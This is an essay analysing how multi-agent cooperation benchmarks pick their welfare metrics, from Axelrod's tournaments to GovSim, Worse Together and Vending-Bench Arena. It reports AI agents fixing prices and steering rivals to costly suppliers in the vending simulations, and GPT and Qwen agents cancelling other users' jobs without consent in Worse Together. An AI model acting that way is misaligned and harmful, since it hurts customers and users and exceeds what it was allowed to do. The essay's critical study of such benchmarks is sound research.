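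The ranking also depended on which opponents took part. Tit-for-tat scored 597 against a program called Graaskamp, while T&C scored only 310. Without Graaskamp, T&C would have won the original tournament with 7,197 points to tit-for-tat's 6,971.

Tit-for-tat won again in Axelrod's second tournament, which had 63 programs, but that win does not settle this objection. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code running and confirmed the result. They also found that the field had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat, which is hard to displace as long as the original entries make up most of the competition. When they ran a larger tournament with all of the more than 250 strategies in their software library, the best of Axelrod's original entries came 16th, according to Knight's blog post of the same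 title. The metric was total points throughout, so rankings can change with the co-players alone. If the metric and the co-players change at the same time, it is hard to tell which one moved the ranking.

### One set of agents, three measures of welfare

In an October 2026 study of self-referenced preferences, Mohamed and colleagues report the collective return, the lowest return of any agent and Nash welfare for the same trained agents. Some agents could see the others' rewards. The rest estimated them by learning a model of their own reward and working out what they would have earned in the other agent's place. Agents of either kind could be benevolent, gaining reward when the others' average rose, or averse to inequality, losing reward for being ahead or behind.

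The table shows two five-agent groups from Clean Up and two from Escape Room. In Escape Room, three of the five agents must pull a lever and lose 1 point each so that the other two can leave through a door and get 10 points each.

| Group | Collective return | Lowest return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up: benevolent, sees others' rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 |
| Clean Up: inequality-averse, estimates others' rewards | about 1,350 | close to 270 | 270 |
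| Escape Room: same agents always pull the lever | 17 | −1 | about 7.0 |
| Escape Room: agents share the lever equally but often fail to open the door | about 4.3 | about 0.9 | about 5.9 |

In Clean Up, the benevolent group scores higher than the second group on collective return but lower on Nash welfare and lowest individual return. The benevolent group's two poorest members did 96% of the cleaning, while its richest member ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. In the second group, every agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and got about a fifth of the apples. That group's collective return was around 12% lower, which most people would probably accept in exchange for the more equal split.

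In Escape Room, Nash welfare instead ranks the unequal group higher. In every group that learned to open the door, the same agents lost points to open it in each episode. Mohamed and colleagues then gave agents a running record of what everyone had earned in earlier episodes, so that an agent would discount its own gains when it had been ahead. This spread the losses, but the groups reached only about a quarter of the best possible total because the agents had no signal of whose turn it was. The lowest-return and Nash figures for Escape Room are calculated from the game's rules, and the last row assumes a perfectly equal split. They show that sharing can reduce the total so much that even a measure designed to favour balance ranks the unequal group higher. If the agents had taken turns without losing any of the 17 points, each would have averaged 3.4 and Nash welfare would have risen to 8.4.

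Results from the third game, Commons Harvest, suggest that Nash welfare should not be treated as a measure of concern for others. Benevolent agents that could see others' rewards had the highest collective return, but almost all of the extra apples went to one agent, and their Nash welfare was lower than that of ordinary self-interested learners. Nash welfare was highest in a control group whose agents ignored one another and had their own rewards rescaled.

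The choice of metric also affected which method looked best. Like most researchers in this field, Mohamed and colleagues tried many settings before choosing which ones to train in full, and they made this choice once by collective return and once by Nash welfare. Over all the settings they tried in Clean Up, selecting by collective return favored agents that saw others' rewards, while selecting by Nash welfare favored agents that estimated them. Two papers that each used only one of these metrics could therefore have recommended different methods, even if all their reported numbers were correct.

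The inequality-averse agents that had shared well in Clean Up stopped cooperating when each agent could see only a small window of the map around itself. Benevolent agents that estimated others' rewards continued to cooperate. Mohamed and colleagues had to retune and retrain the agents for this test, so the result applies to the training methods rather than to the agents trained earlier.

### When the metric matters little

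The choice of metric hardly matters in some settings. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests language models in scenarios based on six two-player games, with two actions for each player. Three measures (the sum, the minimum and Nash welfare) identify the same best outcomes in 90% of the scenarios. They give different best outcomes only in Chicken, where each player would rather the other gave way.

Suppose that both players get 3 if they both give way, but if only one does, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The sum is 6 in either case, so the two outcomes are equally good by that measure. The minimum falls from 3 to 1 and the product from 9 to 5, so only mutual cooperation is best by the other two. The benchmark's main results use the sum alone, which is a reasonable simplification. Changing the measure can shift a model's accuracy (how often it chooses the best outcome) by at most 10 percentage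 points, though that could still reorder models with similar scores. All three measures count both players, so this agreement is not evidence that individual return would give the same ranking.

*M3-BENCH* (2026) goes the other way and scores language-model agents on several properties of the same games. Payoff efficiency is the players' total as a share of the highest possible total. Inequity is the gap between their payoffs, and the exploitation rate counts how often an agent takes advantage of a partner's cooperation. With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournament, one round would score as follows:

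| Outcome | Payoffs | Efficiency | Inequity (gap ÷ 5) | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 1 | 0 | no |
| One defects | 5, 0 | 0.83 | 1 | yes |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0 | no |

The defector scores only slightly lower on efficiency, while inequity and exploitation scores are the same for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Together, the three measures separate all the outcomes, but producing a single ranking still requires deciding how to weigh efficiency against exploitation.

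### Training the same algorithms on three rewards

Coopetition-Gym, which its developers released in May 2026, is the largest retraining experiment of this kind. It consists of 20 games about firms and other parties that cooperate and compete at once, with between two and six agents in the main study. An agent's action is a single number, how much of its resources to put into cooperating. The developers trained 16 learning algorithms in each game with three kinds of reward:

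- Private reward is the agent's own payoff.
- Partner-weighted reward adds a fraction of each partner's payoff to the agent's own.
- Shared reward is the average payoff of everyone in the game.

The weights in the second kind describe how much each party depends on the other. In a game based on Samsung and Sony's joint venture to make LCD screens, Sony gives Samsung's payoff a weight of 0.86, and Samsung gives Sony's a weight of 0.64.

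The algorithms are either independent or centrally trained. Independent learners treat the other agents as part of the environment and learn only from their own experience. Centrally trained algorithms use information about all the agents during training, for example to estimate how good their combined actions are, but each agent acts on its own afterwards. When the developers compared the best algorithm of each class, which class led depended on whether they used private or partner-weighted reward in 11 of the 20 games.

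The developers contradict themselves about the direction. In one summary, they say the centrally trained algorithms lead under private reward. In their detailed result for a game based on Apple's App Store, however, the best independent learner was 8.1% ahead under private reward, 1.7% behind under partner-weighted reward and 3.5% behind under shared reward. They add that 9 of the 11 changes go the same way as the App Store result. If both directions were equally likely, at least 9 of 11 would go this way only about 3% of the time.

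So the summary is probably mistaken, and independent learners probably do lead more often under private reward. But the developers published detailed figures for only one of the 11 games. They promise the pattern for all 20 games in an appendix, but the appendix gives a command for processing the partner-weighted results, which can't show a change between rewards. *Benchmark Results*, the developers' results page (Pant and Yu, 2026), listed the full rankings as forthcoming. The training runs are public, so someone could settle the question by recalculating the rankings for all 20 games.

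A lead of 1.7% is also very small. The developers found that centrally trained algorithms led by 2.9% under partner-weighted reward across the five reciprocity games, which include the App Store game. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 6.8% lead to a 1.5% deficit, and the developers accept that this doesn't settle which class is better. Independent learners led more clearly in other games, by 7.7% in those about trust and 11.8% in those about collective action.

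### Are the three returns comparable?

Private and shared returns both equal the group's per-capita payoff when averaged over all the agents in a game, so these averages are comparable. Partner-weighted returns count the same payoffs more than once, so their average is not comparable with the other two.

Suppose that Samsung and Sony each have a payoff of 100. Their private returns are both 100, but their partner-weighted returns are 164 and 186. The partner-weighted average is 75% higher than the private average, although neither company has done anything differently. The developers nevertheless subtract private from partner-weighted return to measure how much of an algorithm's return comes from the partner terms. In this example, that share would be 75 ÷ 175, or 43%.

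The developers report that in the collective-action games this share grows with the number of agents *n*, roughly as 1 − 1/*n*. The same growth would appear if all *n* agents had the same payoff and each counted the others' payoffs in full, because an agent's own payoff would then make up 1/*n* of its return. So the pattern needn't mean that agents in larger groups learned to cooperate more.

Comparing two algorithms under the same reward avoids the problem of scale, but a change of leader between rewards may still come partly from the scoring. In the joint venture, adding the two partner-weighted returns counts each point of Samsung's payoff as 1.86 and each point of Sony's as 1.64. Consider two algorithms with these invented payoffs:

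| Algorithm | Sony's payoff | Samsung's payoff | Total of private returns | Total of partner-weighted returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 90 | 200 | 347.8 |
| B | 90 | 108 | 198 | 348.5 |

A leads by private return and B leads by partner-weighted return, even if neither algorithm is retrained. The margins are narrow, but so is the margin in the App Store game. To find the effect of retraining, the developers would have to score all the agents by the same measure, such as the total payoff before any weighting. This should be fairly easy because Coopetition-Gym calculates payoffs separately from rewards.

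The comparison may also not reflect the two classes as a whole. Under partner-weighted reward, ISAC was the best independent learner in all four groups of games, while IPPO, another independent learner, earned less than random play in at least three of them. A lead for independent learners is therefore a lead for ISAC, and a benchmark that left ISAC out could reach the opposite conclusion about the class.

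An algorithm can also fail completely when the reward changes. In a game based on the volunteers who develop the Apache web server, three centrally trained algorithms broke down numerically in all 39 of their runs under partner-weighted reward and all 39 under shared reward, but in only 4 of 39 under private reward. The rankings exclude failed runs, so a class of algorithms can lose its best member for reasons unrelated to cooperation. It isn't clear that the type of reward caused the breakdowns, because when the test was repeated with 135 shorter runs, the three algorithms broke down every time under all three rewards.

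## What do benchmarks for language-model agents count as success?

Agents in Melting Pot and Coopetition-Gym learn what to pursue from a reward. A language model is already trained before the test, and the researcher describes the situation to it in a written prompt, which often includes a goal. That goal may differ from the outcome being scored. For example, a researcher can tell each agent to earn as much as it can and then rank models by how well the whole group did.

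### A fishery that has to last

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a renewable resource. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit, so the group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends permanently. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to grazing land and clean river water. All five agents run on the same model, so the scores measure how well a model does with copies of itself.

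Piatti and colleagues report several measures, including the equality measure that Perolat and colleagues used in Commons Harvest. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasts 12 months. Efficiency is the group's total harvest divided by 600 tons, which is what it would get by taking 50 tons every month. These are some of the 2024 results, averaged over 15 runs per model:

| Model | Survival rate | Efficiency | Equality |
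|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 55% | 94% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 49% | 91% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 52% | 94% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 17% | 91% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 17% | 91% |

Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B used up the whole resource in the first month of every run. Their efficiency of 17% is those 100 tons divided by 600. They still scored above 90% on equality because the agents took similar amounts. The survival rate doesn't measure how much a group harvests, so a group that takes 20 tons a month survives every time with an efficiency of only 40%.

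Many of these early failures probably came from poor foresight rather than greed. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence stating how much each agent could take before the resource started to shrink. This gave the agents a calculation without changing their goals, and groups survived four months longer on average.

Newer models can do much better, but their scores depend heavily on the rules. Borah (2026) ran a similar game with four agents in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*. When the agents were equals, groups of GPT-5 agents sustained the resource for all 12 rounds in every run. When one agent, the "king", moved last and could take everything that was left, the resource collapsed in every run, after fewer than four rounds on average. GPT-4o groups survived every run in both versions. A model's survival rate among equals is therefore poor evidence of how it will act when it has power over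 the other agents.

Borah also reuses GovSim's efficiency measure in a game with different payoffs. An agent gets 1 point for taking 3 units from the pool, but if it leaves them there, each of the four agents gets 0.75 points, for a total of 3. The group earns the most by taking nothing, but efficiency reaches its maximum when the group takes half of a full pool every round. Among equals, GPT-4o groups earned more than GPT-5 groups (1,052 points against 925) but had a lower efficiency (0.81 against 1). Total points and efficiency both describe the whole group, but they rank the two models in opposite orders.

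A resource can also outlast some of the agents that depend on it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) simulates a fishery in which each agent needs seven units of fish per round. An agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings starves and leaves the game. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Even in a lake that could easily feed all five agents, 72.5% of runs lasted the full 12 rounds, but only 52.5% did so without anyone starving. A survival rate based on the fish alone would count as successes the 20% of runs that lasted all 12 rounds but in which at least one agent starved.

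Rehm also let agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under the ones that passed. In the rich lake, this raised survival without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, though the gain is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In a harsher version, where the lake's sustainable catch fell to 28 units a round, below the 35 needed, agents who could make laws avoided starvation in only 2.5% of runs.

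Two changes to the harsh version each raised that figure to 27.5%, or 11 runs out of 40. One let the models reason at length before proposing and voting, and the other gave the community a starting treasury of 100 units. With longer reasoning, the community exiled members in all 11 successful runs, whereas with a treasury it kept all five members in 10 of the 11. Rehm's main score counts starvation as failure but not exile, so a community that exiles two members before anyone starves can score the same as one that feeds everybody.

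### One assistant each, or one for everyone

Unlike GovSim, where the agents do not represent users, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that each act for a different user. Its 77 scenarios cover four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code before a release, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings. In each scenario, the paper compared a single agent serving every user, called a coordinator, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The team's agents could message one another, except in a further condition without messaging.

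In one of the computing scenarios, four researchers have jobs that need 288 million tokens of model output overnight, but they share a budget of 100 million. Nadia's tests will inform a product launch review on Monday. Viktor needs results for a paper. Omar's jobs are routine checks, and Rosa's can wait until Friday. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best achievable total. The agents have to infer each job's value from what the users say.

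These are the results for two Claude models when the team could communicate:

| Setting | What counts | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | value of finished jobs | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | value of merged changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

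In the fourth setting, the score measures whether the final order or booking honours one user's request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator did so about twice as often as the team. This score reflects one person's outcome rather than the group's, because a team could honour the request and still leave everyone else unhappy.

Large teams did badly partly because most of their members did nothing. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, an agent often placed the order before reading the messages sent to it. The request had reached that agent in at least 94% of cases but was in the model's context in only 47–67%.

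How individual users fared is harder to tell from these scores. For the four-user computing scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues report the Jain index, which measures evenness and is 1 if all four users get the same share of what they wanted and 0.25 if only one user gets anything. If two users got 80% each and two got nothing, the index would be 0.5. Opus 5 spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models. But perfect evenness isn't the aim here, since Rosa has said her jobs can wait.

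The index also can't show whether a particular user gained or lost by having a separate agent. A coordinator that ranks jobs by importance will drop Omar's routine checks early. Omar might do better with a personal agent that prioritizes those checks, even if the group's total falls by half. If so, the choice between a shared agent and a personal one is itself a social dilemma, and a fall in the group's score is not a reason for Omar to give up a personal agent. Settling this would require comparing each user's results with a shared agent and with a personal one.

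The group score can also reward conduct that users would resent. The software allowed any agent to cancel any job. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. Sonnet 5 did so about 0.6 times, and Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it, presumably because it freed part of the budget for work that could finish. Paliskara and colleagues had to count the cancellations separately to raise the question of whether an agent that cancels a stranger's jobs for the good of the group is cooperative.

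### Success with copies and with others

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) scores agents in self-play and also tests them against players who defect. It adapts the board game Diplomacy, in which seven powers fight over territory. In this version, players score points for supply centres they hold but don't use to support armies, so everyone can do well by disarming.

The main measure is Nash welfare (here the geometric mean of the seven scores) when the same model plays every power. The other is exploitability, or how much one or two players can gain by abandoning the policy that the rest follow. Both are needed because a policy can maximise Nash welfare and still be easy to exploit. Under the policy that does so here, each player occupies an agreed share of the neutral centres and then disbands every army at the end of the first year, which leaves it defenceless against any player who keeps an army.

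The larger models of the time, GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to reach higher Nash welfare than smaller ones, but many agents did no better than random play. None of the agents deterred players who broke the peace. These models are now three years old, so the results are more useful as an example of paired scoring than as evidence about current systems.

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues score a model by its own payoff but measure that payoff in two populations. The first contains all six tested models in equal numbers. The second is what remains after a simulation in which users keep switching to whichever model earns more. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. With contracts available, three of the models scored as follows:

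| Model | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

A score above 1 can't come from cooperation alone. In these four games, no outcome has a higher total than full cooperation, and payments under a contract only move points between players. Gemini's extra 0.14 therefore came from other players' shares. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a tendency that lost it fewer points once the models that occasionally defected had become rare. Claude ranks below Qwen in the mixed population but above it in the adapted one.

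### Vending machines and their customers

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, scores them by money. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes its single-agent test, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, handling stock, prices and suppliers. Vending-Bench Arena puts several such businesses in the same place. Their agents can email, trade with and pay one another, but each still tries to finish with the largest balance.

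Models have repeatedly used these emails to fix prices. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised bottled water to $3, and that it steered competitors towards expensive suppliers. In a July 2026 round, the agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. According to the TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed.

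Sol finished that round first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Opus 5 had led the single-agent test with an average of $11,182. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives that figure as the result of the competition, which would make Opus 5 the winner rather than the runner-up, but the article seems to mix up the two tests.

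A cartel looks like a success on nearly every metric that counts only the sellers. In an invented case, three sellers each buy bottles at $1.50, sell 100 of them at $1.65 and make $15. If all three charge $2.15 instead and sell 80 bottles each, each makes $52. Every seller gains, so individual return, collective return, the lowest return and Nash welfare all rise, and the returns stay perfectly equal.

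Customers buy 60 fewer bottles and pay 50 cents more for each of the 240 they still buy, or $120 in all. The sellers together gain $111, which is less than the customers lose. Conitzer and Oesterheld warned about this kind of collusion.

Counting the customers also changes which actions look cooperative. Sol's price of $2.14 broke an agreement that the other two sellers had kept, but it also gave customers a slightly cheaper drink and a sign that the cartel might not last. A benchmark that rewarded agents for keeping agreements would have lowered Sol's score for the only move in the episode that helped the public.

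Andon Labs looks for misconduct but reports it separately from the balance. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Opus 4.8 a step forward in alignment and a step back in performance. The model still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors. The leaderboard shows only the worse performance.

By contrast, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in an Arena match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. The emails are further evidence of a difference, since Fable 5 sent messages about coordination at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8, even after Andon Labs adjusted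 for Fable 5 writing more overall.

Other benchmarks also leave people out of their scores. In GovSim's river version, five factories pollute 1% of the clean water for each pallet of goods they make, and the clean water doubles each month. The arithmetic is the same as the fishery's, so a group gets the maximum efficiency score by polluting half the river every month. The score doesn't include the effects on anyone who drinks from the river downstream.

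Designers can avoid this, as *Worse Together* does in its clinic. An urgent patient can get an appointment only if another patient loses one, and the case counts as a success only if that other patient gets a new booking. A vending benchmark could similarly report the average price customers paid and the refunds they were owed but never got. Those figures could reveal a cartel even if they weren't part of the main score.

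### When the prompt states the goal

Most of these tests tell the agent what to pursue:

| Test | Goal in the prompt | Outcome in the score |
|---|---|---|
| GovSim | its own long-run income | the group's survival, harvest and equality |
| Shared computing budget, one agent per user | its own user's request | the value of everyone's finished jobs |
| Shared computing budget, coordinator | "Do your best for everyone" | the value of everyone's finished jobs |
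| CoopEval | its own total points | its own total points |
| Vending-Bench Arena | being among the most profitable | its own final balance |

When a model follows an instruction to maximize its own points, its behavior shows how obedient and capable it is, but reveals much less about what it would do if left to choose. CoopEval is the clearest case. Without contracts or any other mechanism, the average model captured only 7% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 80% with contracts. But an agent instructed to maximize its own points should defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

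GPT-4o, the oldest model that Tewolde and colleagues tested, still cooperated about half the time in most of these one-shot games and had the lowest payoff of the six models. This cooperation was not necessarily generous. In some cases, GPT-4o identified the action with the higher payoff but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Individual return can't be used here to distinguish generosity from confusion.

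The Arena prompt puts more pressure on agents to make money. As quoted on the web page *Andon Labs*, which summarises the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, it tells agents that they are competing and threatens to shut down those that make too little. Like any contest for rank, this also gives them a motive for spite. Price-fixing under such a prompt is still evidence of what a model may do for an ambitious employer, but it is weaker evidence that the model would collude if simply asked to run a shop.

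In GovSim, the agents' instructions and the group's score conflict less than they seem to. An agent that wants a high income over many months has a selfish reason to keep the fishery alive, so survival can reflect patience as much as concern for others. Piatti and colleagues changed the goal in a further experiment with GPT-4o. After three months, a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare joined four established agents. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and equality from 94% to 72%. All five agents ran on the same model, so a difference between models can't explain the drop. Part of it may be due to the newcomer not having seen the earlier months.

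The wording also complicates the main comparison in *Worse Together*. The coordinator was given a group goal and every user's request, while each team member started with one user's request. Some of the gap may therefore come from the agents' information and goals rather than the number of agents. The results of the attempted remedies support this. In the code queue, Opus 5 teams that had no one in charge but learned the release manager's order of priorities reached about 97% of the best possible value, more than the coordinator. In the clinic, three added instructions, including a rule against putting off urgent patients, raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, while the coordinator reached 84% without those instructions.

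Rehm measured the effect of wording most directly, by changing a short note in the prompt while keeping the proposed law the same. The law would remove a named agent from the fishery. Models approved their own removal between 2.5% and 91% of the time, depending on the note, which might appeal to duty towards the community or to self-interest. The notes made little difference when fish were plentiful, but a very large difference when the lake could no longer feed everyone. A benchmark that used only one of these notes could have reported that the same models were almost entirely selfish or almost entirely self-sacrificing, depending on the note.

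Even so, models can behave differently under the same prompt. In the shared computing budget, every model received the same requests, policy and power to cancel other people's jobs. Opus 5 never cancelled one without consent, while the GPT and Qwen models did so several times a night. A difference between models under identical instructions is better evidence of disposition than any model's score alone. The evidence would be stronger if the difference persisted when the users' requests asked the agents to consider one another, or when they stated no goal.
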